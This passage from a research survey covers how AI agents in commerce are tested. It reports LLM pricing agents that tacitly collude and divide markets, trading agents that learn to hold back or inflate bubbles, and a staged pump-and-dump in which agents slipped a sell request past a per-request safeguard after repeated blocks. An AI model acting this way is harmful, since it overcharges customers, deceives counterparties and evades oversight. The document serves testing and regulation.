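Of the six, technical constraints are the best protection against prompt injection, because they limit the damage even when the agent has been deceived. They work only if the agent cannot switch them off. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites earlier research on the weakness of relying on an LLM alone for security procedures, which is another reason to run such checks in ordinary code.

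Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough and propose four levels of protection. For an agent that only reads public information, a self-description is enough. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions, narrow permissions and perhaps a small deposit. Larger transactions need proof each time and a deposit or insurance that covers the worst likely loss, and critical ones also need human oversight. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for finding and choosing agents through a blockchain, likewise ties security to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis, but its checks are optional unless the other party insists on them.

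This is a sensible starting point, but it comes from an analysis of designs rather than measured failure rates. Judging each transaction by its own size also misses harm that builds up from many small ones, which can happen on a shared market.

### How one failure leads to another

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce, group the threats into five classes:

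- Agent integrity covers attacks on the agent itself, such as prompt injection or a malicious tool.
- Transaction authorisation covers payments and trades that the principal did not approve.
- Trust between agents includes false identities and misleading claims.
- Market manipulation includes groups of agents that work together to move prices.
- Regulatory compliance covers cases where an agent's autonomy makes it harder for a firm to meet its legal duties.

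The classes overlap. A prompt injection can lead to an unauthorised trade, and enough such trades can move a market. Mao and colleagues looked for paths by which a failure in one part of a system could cause harm in another while bypassing the second part's defences. They found 12, but mark three as more speculative because there is less direct evidence for them. About three quarters of the 142 works in their collection came from following references and deliberately adding documents, such as industry reports, that academic databases cover poorly. This is reasonable for a new field, but it means the collection cannot show which failures are most common.

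Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform, Virtuals, without escrow or verification. Escrow means a third party holds the money until the seller delivers. Virtuals' protocol now includes escrow and lets an evaluator agent decide whether the work meets the agreed terms. This helps a buyer who receives nothing, but an attacker who controls the evaluator can decide who gets paid.

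Visa, Mastercard and blockchain developers are each working on ways for agents to prove their identity, but these approaches are not consistent with one another, according to *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. A hotel may therefore receive a valid credential that it cannot check.

### Valid authority and poor judgement

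Proof of authority does not show that an agent's judgement is sound or its intentions good. Hu and Rong say this of cryptographic proof in general, because an agent can prove that it correctly followed a harmful policy. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 5 had full authority to negotiate with the suppliers it misled. All twenty agents that sold shares in the opening example would have passed every identity and authority check, because their investors had told them to sell at £98.

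These checks mainly protect the counterparty. When an agent books a room for a traveller, the hotel needs to know that the traveller will honour the booking and that the payment is valid, but it has little reason to care whether the agent could have found a better room. The traveller does care about that, so a test has to check both whether the hotel can rely on the booking and whether the agent served the traveller well.

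For the hotel, a tester can submit expired mandates, bookings above the limit, approvals that another agent has already used and authority that the traveller has withdrawn. The correct response is known in advance, so ordinary code can score the results. For the traveller, the tester needs bookings that satisfy every signed limit but include some that the traveller would refuse. Suppose the system blocks all 100 invalid requests, but the traveller would have refused 15 of the 100 valid bookings. A report of "no unauthorised purchases" would be accurate but omit all 15. Rerunning the same bookings with the traveller asked to approve each one at the end would show how many of those mistakes a final human check catches.

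## Testing whether pricing agents keep prices above the competitive level

An agent can have valid authority, serve its principal well and still raise prices for people it does not represent. If competition would bring the price of the kettle down to £25 but both shops' agents settle on £30, every customer pays £5 extra. Tacit collusion involves no agreement that a tester could find, so the tester lets the agents set prices for hundreds of rounds in a simulated market and measures how far their prices stay above the competitive level.

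### The repeated pricing game

In each round, the sellers choose their prices at the same time. Customers then decide what to buy, and before the next round each seller sees its own sales and usually its rivals' prices. The benchmarks are the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, and the monopoly price, which one owner of all the shops would charge.

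Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) use a small model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to show how repetition can keep prices high. For example, suppose each of two sellers sells 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, and each unit costs 1 to supply. A seller earns the most by charging 3 plus a quarter of its rival's price. The competitive price is 4, because if one seller charges 4, the other's best reply is also 4. Each then sells 6 units and earns 3 × 6 = 18. A single owner of both shops would charge 5.5.

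| Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

A seller that cuts its price from 5.5 to 4 gains 2.25 in that round. If the rival responds by charging 4 from then on, the seller loses 2.25 in every later round. Whether the cut pays depends on the seller's discount factor, the weight it gives each round's profit relative to the previous round's. At a factor of 0.5, keeping the price at 5.5 is worth 20.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 40.5. Cutting is worth 22.5 + 18 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …), which is also 40.5. Collusion at 5.5 therefore holds only if both sellers have a discount factor of at least (22.5 − 20.25) ÷ (22.5 − 18) = 0.5.

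The model lets a seller cut only to the competitive price. A seller free to choose would cut to 4.375 and earn 22.78, which raises the threshold discount factor slightly, to 0.53. Under the model's rule, sellers need less patience to sustain lower collusive prices. They need a discount factor of only 0.33 for a price of 5, and 0.17 for a price of 4.5. If the rival notices only half of all price cuts, the threshold at 5.5 rises to 0.67.

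Researchers often report results as an index:

index = (price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, so a price of 4.75 in this example scores 0.5. Most of the experiments below use a different demand formula, with a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Because the monopoly price in that market is 31% above the competitive one, a price only 22% above the competitive level has an index of 0.73.

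A high index does not prove collusion, because an agent that is bad at pricing may also charge too much. Testers can check for this by first making the agent the only seller and seeing whether it finds the monopoly price.

### High prices without any instruction to collude

Much simpler software can already learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* with pairs of Q-learning programs, which score each price in each situation and update the scores by trial and error. The programs responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, and this punishment faded over several rounds. However, such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them.

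LLMs avoid the long training, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They first tested each of five models as the only seller. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, while the other four never did.

Two GPT-4 agents then competed in runs of 300 rounds. Before each decision, each agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, its own sales and profits, both sellers' prices from up to 100 earlier rounds, and notes it had written for itself. Neither was given the demand formula or told that its rival was software. Unlike the agents in the vending-machine contest, these two could not exchange messages.

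Fish and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise the user's long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation with a rival or punishment of it. They compared two versions of the instructions that differed by only a few lines. The profit wording repeated the goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording encouraged riskier experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times.

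Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting wording, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, an index of about 0.5. The profit wording led to much higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly level, and total profits came close to the monopoly maximum. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more, all 20 answers under each wording were yes.

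This sensitivity makes it hard to approve an agent by reading its instructions, since few people would guess that the profit wording was the more harmful one. Asking the agent is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT, it replied that it would not help a seller collude.

Wording had a similar effect in auctions, where agents harm the seller if they keep their bids low. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed bids up to its full value. The agents made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when reminded that higher bids win more often.

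The main result held up when Fish and colleagues tested the profit wording again in February 2026, in 21 runs with the newer model GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 (an index of 0.70) and the median was 1.72 (an index of 0.55). Fish and colleagues also cite their own follow-up work, in which they found the tendency to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, independently repeated the experiment with the same market and prompts, using DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit wording. With the undercutting wording, they did so in only 29% of runs, and the average price was below the competitive level. The wording therefore affected prices in this model too, but Garra did not reproduce the finding that both wordings raise prices.

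### Fear of a price war as a cause

The agents' notes suggest that they avoid undercutting each other to prevent a price war. Of the 239 sentences in the notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and most of these came from agents with the profit wording. But those 239 are only about 0.3% of the 88,419 sentences in the notes, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

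To test whether an agent's notes affect its prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, about 9% of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices.

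Erasing the other notes might have raised prices by itself, so Fish and colleagues ran a comparison in which they erased the same notes but inserted a sentence about undercutting the competitor. Prices fell by 0.038, which is good evidence that the content of the written reasoning affects the price. The result does not show that fear of price wars explains most of the overcharge, because the effect is small and each trial covered only one round.

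The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the profit wording, an agent charged about 1 cent less in the round after a rival cut its price by 10 cents. With the undercutting wording, it charged about 0.2 cents less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But a seller that isn't trying to punish a rival also lowers its price when the rival does. In the worked example, its best reply is to cut its price by a quarter as much as the rival did.

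A more direct test would force one agent to cut its price for a single round, then let it set its own prices again. If the other agent drops its price below the most profitable level for that round and later raises it again, punishment is the likely explanation. The tester would need to rerun the same rounds without the forced cut for comparison.

### Agents that differ from each other

Fish and colleagues used identical agents in their main experiment, but real competitors are rarely identical. Keppo and colleagues therefore varied one feature at a time. They used an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and ran each pairing ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. The prompts set a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. The index in the table is calculated from the average price.

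| Pairing | Average price | Above the competitive price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | about 0% | 0.00 |

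The first three rows fit the model's predictions about patience and information. The result for different model sizes is less intuitive. In the run that Keppo and colleagues examined closely, the larger model held its price fairly steady early on, while the smaller one experimented before settling near the larger model's price. The agents took more than twice as long as two equal models to reach a stable price, but customers paid almost the same in the end.

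An agent's patience may also depend on how the prompt describes it. Fish and colleagues added a line to their undercutting prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' notes became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. This does not conflict with the result for a numerical discount factor of 0, which is a much stronger instruction. Still, a tester cannot assume that telling an agent to prefer early profits makes it short-sighted.

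Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of sellers, and reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level for three, four and five patient agents. These percentages understate the overcharge because they use the competitive price for two sellers, and under the same demand formula the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The last three columns below correct for this.

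| Sellers | Average price | Reported increase | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Corrected increase | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three agents reached the full monopoly price. Five agents never settled on a common price, but even the lowest of their five prices in the final round was about 15% above the competitive level. After the correction, the results still support the classical expectation that collusion gets harder with more sellers, for three sellers upwards, but they no longer support the conclusion that five sellers are enough to bring competitive prices.

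Mixing types of pricing software can also leave prices above the competitive level, even when those prices don't stabilize. When Keppo and colleagues paired an LLM with a Q-learning program, the two never reached a stable common price, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that such mixtures disrupt collusion. But the lower of the two final prices was still 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8% above it if the program kept learning. The 8% figure is slightly higher than in the pairing with unequal data.

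The title's claim of fragility looks even weaker with a newer model. Keppo and colleagues repeated four of the pairings with GPT-5-mini, five times each. On average, two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price, a patient agent and a short-sighted one charged 36% above it, and a pair with unequal data charged 42% above it. Differences between the agents again lowered the price, but all three averages were above the monopoly price.

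The sellers priced 57% above the competitive level, where each would earn only about 7% more than under competition, compared with 51% more at the monopoly price. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents made the opposite mistake and charged 1.05, barely above cost, when a competent seller would have charged 1.47. Some of what looks like collusion or competition by GPT-5-mini may therefore be poor pricing, so the test with a single seller should come first.

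### What the agent can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of information more closely by comparing two ways of connecting the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, to a market.

In the first design, which resembles that of Fish and colleagues, the agent names one price each round after reading a list of past rounds that includes its rival's prices. In the second, the agent reads a summary of how well each of its own prices has done, but doesn't see its rival's prices. It assigns a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and ordinary code draws a price from these probabilities for the next 25 or 50 rounds. The second design is much cheaper because 300 rounds need 6 or 12 calls to the model instead of 300.

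Bichler and colleagues first used a market with identical goods, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Competition is harshest in such a market and should push prices almost down to cost. But pairs of agents with the first design kept prices so high that customers received only 15% of the total surplus, compared with 95% with the second design.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the first design one feature at a time, using the market from the earlier studies, where a higher-priced seller still keeps some customers. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the raw list with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete second design lowered it to 0.13. Each version had only five runs, with widely varying results,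 so the ranking of the versions is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents saw raw histories that included the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes mentioned the rival, for example the need to avoid a price war. When they saw summaries with the rival's prices hidden, only 3–6% did. An agent that cannot see its rival's prices has less to say about provoking the rival, so its notes focus more on which of its own prices sold well.

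Hiding prices does not always protect customers, though. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent of the first design with one that read summaries and gave probabilities every round. When both saw each other's prices, the market price ended close to 0.36, the most customers would pay. When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, it learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The market price then rose and fell in cycles, averaging 0.26, still far above the cost of 0.10. In both cases, the agent with less information or coarser control over its price earned at least about two thirds of the profit by undercutting the other.

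These mixed markets and the markets with more sellers had one run each. The market with three agents of the first design ended at 0.26, and the market with four ended at the maximum of 0.36. This adds to the doubt about relying on more sellers to protect against high prices, though it doesn't establish that a fourth seller raises them.

Firms will adopt these agents only if they earn more than existing software does. Agents of the second design earned 71–72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four standard learning programs, mainly by undercutting them while they were still learning. Customers received 72–84% of the surplus, so an agent can be profitable without raising prices.

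The high-price design was also vulnerable to undercutting. One established learning program that used its rival's visible prices set its own a step or two below the agent's and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave up its high price and both prices fell to about 0.19. A tester who only pairs an agent with a copy of itself would miss both this and the cycles in the mixed markets.

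### Sellers that divide the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by specialising in different goods. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two sellers and two goods. The sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and each good's price was 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main setting, each seller could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Each run paired two copies of the same model for 50 rounds.

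Lin and colleagues measured market division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. With two sellers, it ranges from 0.5, when they share a market equally, to 1, when one has it all. Competing sellers would specialise somewhat because each has lower costs for one good, but the index would still be only about 0.54.

In a run with GPT-4.1, the index reached 1 for both goods. Customers received 73% of the surplus they would have had under competition, close to the 67% they would have had under full monopoly. The agents also divided the markets when their costs differed only slightly, at 49 and 50. Several of the six models tested could divide the markets effectively, but only a few restricted output enough to harm customers.

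Agents never returned to a market they had left. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation, because returning would have raised their short-term profit. In the main setting, a seller earning the monopoly profit of 1,800 on its own good could have added 200 by selling 20 units of the other good.

A simpler explanation is that the agents may have stopped considering the other market. They saw data from only the previous 15 rounds, so after a longer absence the data included none of their own sales there, though their notes might have preserved that knowledge. To separate the two explanations, a tester could make one agent sell a small quantity in the market it had abandoned and see whether the other agent retaliates. Recording who sells what to whom would also help, because a tester who looks only at prices could miss market division.

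### What brings prices down

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without telling them how. The average price set by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, which is far below the competitive price and close to cost. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would add the sentence voluntarily, and an outsider could not easily check whether a firm had added it.

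Garra compared a milder warning with two other remedies, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and seven runs for each condition.

| Remedy | Index with the profit wording | Index with the undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller that sets random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

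The penalty imitates the damages a cartel might have to pay. Each round, a formula turns the average market price into a probability of detection. The software multiplies that probability by the seller's accumulated overcharges and subtracts the result from the profit shown to the agent. The agents had no information about the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. They seem to have learned only that high prices earned less profit.

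This result is promising, but the simulated regulator knows the competitive price exactly. A real regulator would have to estimate that price, and if its estimate were too low, it would punish sellers for competing. The difference in results between the warning and the penalty is also uncertain, because each condition had only seven runs.

The third seller had the largest effect, even though it set prices randomly around the old competitive price of 1.47 and did not try to undercut anyone. Part of the fall comes from ordinary competition from an extra seller, which the index accounts for by using a lower competitive price of 1.38. The rest may come from the other sellers finding it hard to coordinate with one that does not respond. Adding a seller is also the hardest of the three remedies to apply, because somebody has to supply a real product at those prices.

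Bichler and colleagues suggest that online platforms could give pricing agents delayed or summarised information instead of rivals' raw prices. Their results from mixed markets show that this rule would not guarantee low prices. It would also do little where agents can read rivals' prices on public websites. Keppo and colleagues mention another option from earlier research on Q-learning, in which the platform steers customers towards cheaper sellers. This makes cutting prices more rewarding and doesn't require access to anyone's prompt.

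### Evidence from real markets

A fair criticism of these experiments is that most involve two sellers, stable demand and no stock to manage. Fish and colleagues partly addressed this by making demand vary randomly and, in a separate test, giving one seller a better product. Prices stayed above the competitive level in both tests. Other complications could weaken the effect or reverse it. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found evidence that prices may be lower when algorithms set advertising bids as well as prices.

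People can also disrupt collusion between pricing algorithms. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in an experiment chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The study found only limited evidence that algorithms helped collusion, because people repeatedly overrode the algorithm's price or undercut a rival's, which discouraged others from using it. The study notes that this may understate the effect of algorithms, since firms that expect an algorithm to raise profits would adopt it more readily. Firms also use agents to hand over the whole task, which makes overriding less likely.

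The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the paper used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to isolate the effect of the software.

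According to a working paper listed under Assad, adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. These percentages apply to margins, not pump prices, so if a station keeps 10 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds 2.8 cents.

The comparison with local monopolies is the most persuasive part. If the software only helped stations understand their customers, a station without competitors should have benefited too. Neither monopoly stations nor pairs in which only one station adopted the software showed an effect, which suggests that the software changed how competitors responded to each other.

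This does not show that the programs learned to collude independently. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated an early version of the study as weak positive evidence and noted that nobody knew whether the stations were using the same algorithm. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the petrol study, discuss in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) how a common supplier might coordinate the firms that use its software. The effect on drivers would be the same, but rules for the supplier could address coordination through shared software, whereas independent learning would call for changes to each station's incentives or information.

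The petrol software also predates LLM agents. Evidence from it supports the view that pricing programs can weaken competition in real markets with only two sellers, but cannot show how large the effect of LLMs would be. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing. Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to have produced enough public data.

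Researchers could measure the effect through a staggered rollout. If a chain introduced an LLM pricing agent in some towns before others, they could compare its margins in towns where it has no local rival, where its rival uses no agent, and where both sellers use one. A rise in margins only in the last group would match the petrol result. If researchers had records of when each seller adopted an agent and which model it used, they would not have to infer either from prices.

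## Testing whether trading agents collude or manipulate prices

Speculators who avoid competing with each other may trade too little, which is harder to notice than the excessive prices charged by pricing agents that avoid competing. These speculators know something about a share's value that its price does not yet reflect. They profit by buying before the price catches up, but their orders push it up and reveal what they know.

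Suppose two speculators learn that a share priced at £100 is worth £112. Each share they buy adds 1p to the price, and everyone pays the final price.

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | £108.00 | £1,600 | £1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | £106.00 | £1,800 | £1,800 |
| 450 | 300 | £107.50 | £2,025 | £1,350 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, because neither speculator can gain by changing only its own order. In the second row, both hold back as a cartel would, and both earn more. The third row shows that this is hard to sustain because, as in the pricing game, either speculator can gain at the other's expense if it alone stops holding back.

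When speculators hold back their trading, the harm differs from that of an overpriced product. The price moves only half of the way to the share's true value, instead of two thirds as it does under competition. Whoever sells to the speculators receives £106 a share instead of £108, and the price becomes a less accurate guide for anyone who relies on it to judge the company.

### A market with informed traders and noise

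Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether software can learn to hold back in this way. They extended a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. Their market has four kinds of participant:

- A few informed speculators receive private signals about an asset's value.
- Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value.
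- Information-insensitive investors, such as institutions hedging a risk, ignore short-term news and trade towards the asset's long-run average value.
- A market maker sets the price. It sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, and weighs the cost of holding unsold stock against the cost of setting a wrong price.

Each round has a new asset, whose true value becomes known at the end. A speculator can then compare the price with that value to estimate how aggressively the others traded.

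In the simulations, Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners from the pricing experiments, took the speculators' place. Each program sees the last round's price and value and the current value, then chooses how much to trade. After the round, it updates its score for that order size in that situation:

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × (profit + discounted best score in the next situation)

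The weight w determines how quickly new results replace old ones. The programs could not communicate, and they had no information about their rivals or about how the market produced their profits. They still earned more than the competitive profit across a wide range of settings, in one of two ways.

### Learning to punish hard trading

The first route works much like a cartel that watches the price to catch cheats. According to Dou and colleagues, the programs arrive at it in roughly five steps:

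1. Early on, every program tries order sizes at random. Trading hard on news earns the most against such opponents, so it gets high scores.
2. As the random trials become rarer, all the programs trade hard against one another. Prices respond strongly to news, and the scores for hard trading sink towards the competitive level.
3. Occasional trials show that cautious trading earns more in one situation, when the last price responded only moderately to the asset's value. The programs start to trade cautiously there.
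4. Cautious trading by everyone makes the next price respond moderately too, so the same situation keeps coming back.
5. After a strong price response, hard trading still has the best score. All the programs switch to it for a while, and profits fall.

The last step works as a punishment, although no program was designed to punish. A program that trades aggressively gains in that round but loses later because its rivals do the same.

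This only works if speculators can tell from the price who has been trading aggressively. In the two-speculator example, suppose each speculator treats a price above £107 as a sign of cheating. If the noise traders' net orders follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 shares, the price exceeds £107 in about 2% of rounds in which both speculators hold back and in 84% of rounds in which one buys 450 shares. If the standard deviation is 200 shares, these figures become 31% and 60%, so speculators who hold back would face punishment in nearly a third of rounds.

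The first route also requires many information-insensitive investors. Without them, speculators have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know, and their orders then affect the price too little for rivals to monitor their trading.

### Learning to trade too timidly

When there is a lot of noise, the programs reach a similar result by mistake. Noise traders can push the price for or against a speculator in any round, and larger orders gain or lose more when they do. A £1 move changes the profit on 450 shares by £450, but on 300 shares by £300.

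Suppose hard trading earns £2,000 a round on average and cautious trading £1,800, and both scores start out accurate. The weight w is 0.2, and for simplicity the programs ignore future rounds. After one unlucky round in which hard trading earns £500, its score falls to 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 500 = £1,700. The program then switches to cautious trading and rarely tries hard trading again, so the low score is rarely corrected. A lucky round that earns £3,500 raises the score to £2,300, but this has no lasting effect, because the program keeps trading hard and later results bring the score back to about £2,000.

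Unlucky results therefore affect the programs' choices for longer than lucky ones, and the programs stop using the order sizes whose results vary most. If only one program traded this cautiously, it would leave more profit to its rivals. But all the programs learn by the same rule, so they all trade cautiously, and as a group they earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the first route "artificial intelligence".

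The outcome depends heavily on the learning rate, w. With w at 0.05, the same unlucky round would lower the score only to £1,925, and the program would keep trading hard. Consistent with this, Dou and colleagues found in a March 2025 draft that collusive profits from this route rose as the programs gave less weight to old results.

### Telling the two routes apart

| | Punishing hard trading | Timid trading |
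|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | A lot of noise, or few such investors |
| Effect of less noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of more weight on future profit | More collusion | Little change |
| Who mainly pays | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

Both routes reduce liquidity, making it harder for others to trade without moving the price, and make prices less informative. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) includes a chart of profits against noise that shows collusion at low and high noise levels but not in between. A tester who tries only one moderate level could therefore pass agents that collude when noise is lower or higher.

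A tester can distinguish punishment from timid learning by forcing one agent to trade aggressively for a single round, like the forced price cut suggested for pricing agents. If the other agents trade more aggressively in response and later ease off, they are probably punishing it. If they carry on as before, timid learning is more likely, and the tester can try a slower learning rate. The comparison run without the forced trade needs the same random noise, and the forced order must be large enough to show up in the price.

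### Planning agents that create bubbles

The programs above react to what happened last. In a second project, the same three researchers enabled the programs to plan by anticipating how their trades would change later opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains investors who buy because the price is rising and sell because it is falling. Other traders who might correct the price have limited means to do so.

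The planning agents learned to exploit the investors who chase prices. When good news arrives, the agents buy heavily together and lift the price above the asset's new value. The price chasers then buy too, and the agents sell to them as the price comes back down. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

Coordination is harder here than in the earlier model. Suppose news raises a share's value to £110, but the scheme has taken its price to £120. Two agents hold 1,000 shares each, and every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by £5. If they sell together, each receives an average of £115 a share. If one sells first, it receives £117.50 and the other £112.50. Although the plan suited both agents at the start, each can now make £2,500 more by selling first than by selling together. Dou adds that a deviation is hard to punish if no large bubble forms. The agents still found ways to stay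 coordinated without communicating, using a more complex version of the price triggers described above. They settled on these destabilising strategies when price chasing was strong.

The two projects found opposite problems. Reactive programs trade too little, and prices move too little in response to news, whereas planning agents trade too much, so prices overshoot and then reverse. A monitor that looks for unusually quiet trading would miss these bubbles, which Goldstein considers the more worrying result for regulators responsible for stability.

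### LLM agents in double auctions

LLM agents can talk to each other, unlike Q-learning programs. Researchers can test what difference this makes in a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price.

Suppose five sellers each have one item, with costs of £80, £84, £88, £92 and £96. Five buyers would pay at most £100, £96, £92, £88 and £84. Competition leads to three trades at around £90, with a total gain of £18 for the buyers and £18 for the sellers. If the sellers all refuse to go below £95, only two buyers remain. If the two sellers with the lowest costs make the sales, sellers gain £26 and buyers £6, and the combined gain falls by £4 because the third trade doesn't happen. The seller with a cost of £88 has lost its sale and would do better to undercut the others at £94. To prevent this, the sellers would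 need something like a promise to let it sell next time, which is much easier to make in words than through prices.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used LLM agents as sellers in simulated double auctions. Letting the sellers communicate directly made them more inclined to collude. Their tendency to collude also depended on the model and on pressures such as oversight or urgent demands from an authority figure.

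The pricing agents in the previous section kept prices high without exchanging messages, so banning messages may not prevent collusion. A useful extra test would let agents exchange messages for the first half of a run and then block them. If prices stay high, the agents no longer need messages to keep them there, and a ban introduced after they have reached an understanding would come too late. A control group should be able to exchange messages only about something unrelated to prices, because extra text in the prompt might itself change the agents' bids.

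### Manipulation that no single order reveals

Some manipulation, such as a pump-and-dump, depends on deceiving other traders. The organisers buy an asset, talk up its price and sell it to the people they have persuaded. Each step can look ordinary on its own. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a safeguard checks one request at a time.

The experiment consisted of eight 72-round runs of a simulated cryptocurrency exchange, each with ten agents that all used Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents could trade, send messages and launch their own tokens. In four of the runs, an LLM judged each financial request before it reached the exchange and allowed, flagged or blocked it. Flagged requests still went through, and the judge did not control messages.

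One agent, GoldenWhale, had instructions to launch a token, attract small investors and plan an exit, and another, CryptoGuru, had instructions to promote it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents would think of such a scheme themselves, but it does show how the scheme unfolds around the safeguard, as in this run with a token called MOON.

| Round | What the agents did | Verdict | Tokens held at the end of the round |
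|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GoldenWhale launched MOON and privately asked CryptoGuru to promote it | Flagged | GoldenWhale: 35 million |
| 2 | CryptoGuru bought, publicly predicted a three- to fivefold rise and privately planned to sell | Flagged | CryptoGuru: 0.95 million |
| 2 | HappyTrader, a small investor, bought and cited the prediction | Allowed | HappyTrader: 1.77 million |
| 3 | GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru tried to sell, and GoldenWhale announced a completed sale | Both blocked | No change for either |
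| 3 | HappyTrader sold about half | Flagged | HappyTrader: 0.89 million |
| 49–52 | GoldenWhale made four more attempts to swap its tokens | All blocked | GoldenWhale: 35 million |
| 53 | GoldenWhale tried again | Flagged | GoldenWhale: 0 |

The safeguard blocked GoldenWhale five times and then let a similar request through. It is unclear whether the scheme hurt HappyTrader. Its cash fell by about $4,000 in the round when it bought and rose by about $4,140 in the round when it sold half, so it may have come out ahead. Li and colleagues therefore report a pattern consistent with a pump-and-dump but don't claim that anyone lost money.

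They distinguish three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, messages and requests fit a scheme. At the next, balances or positions also change as expected, as in the MOON case. At the highest, the records also support a finding that a particular participant suffered a loss or was blocked from exiting. These distinctions keep a tester from reporting a boastful message as a completed fraud.

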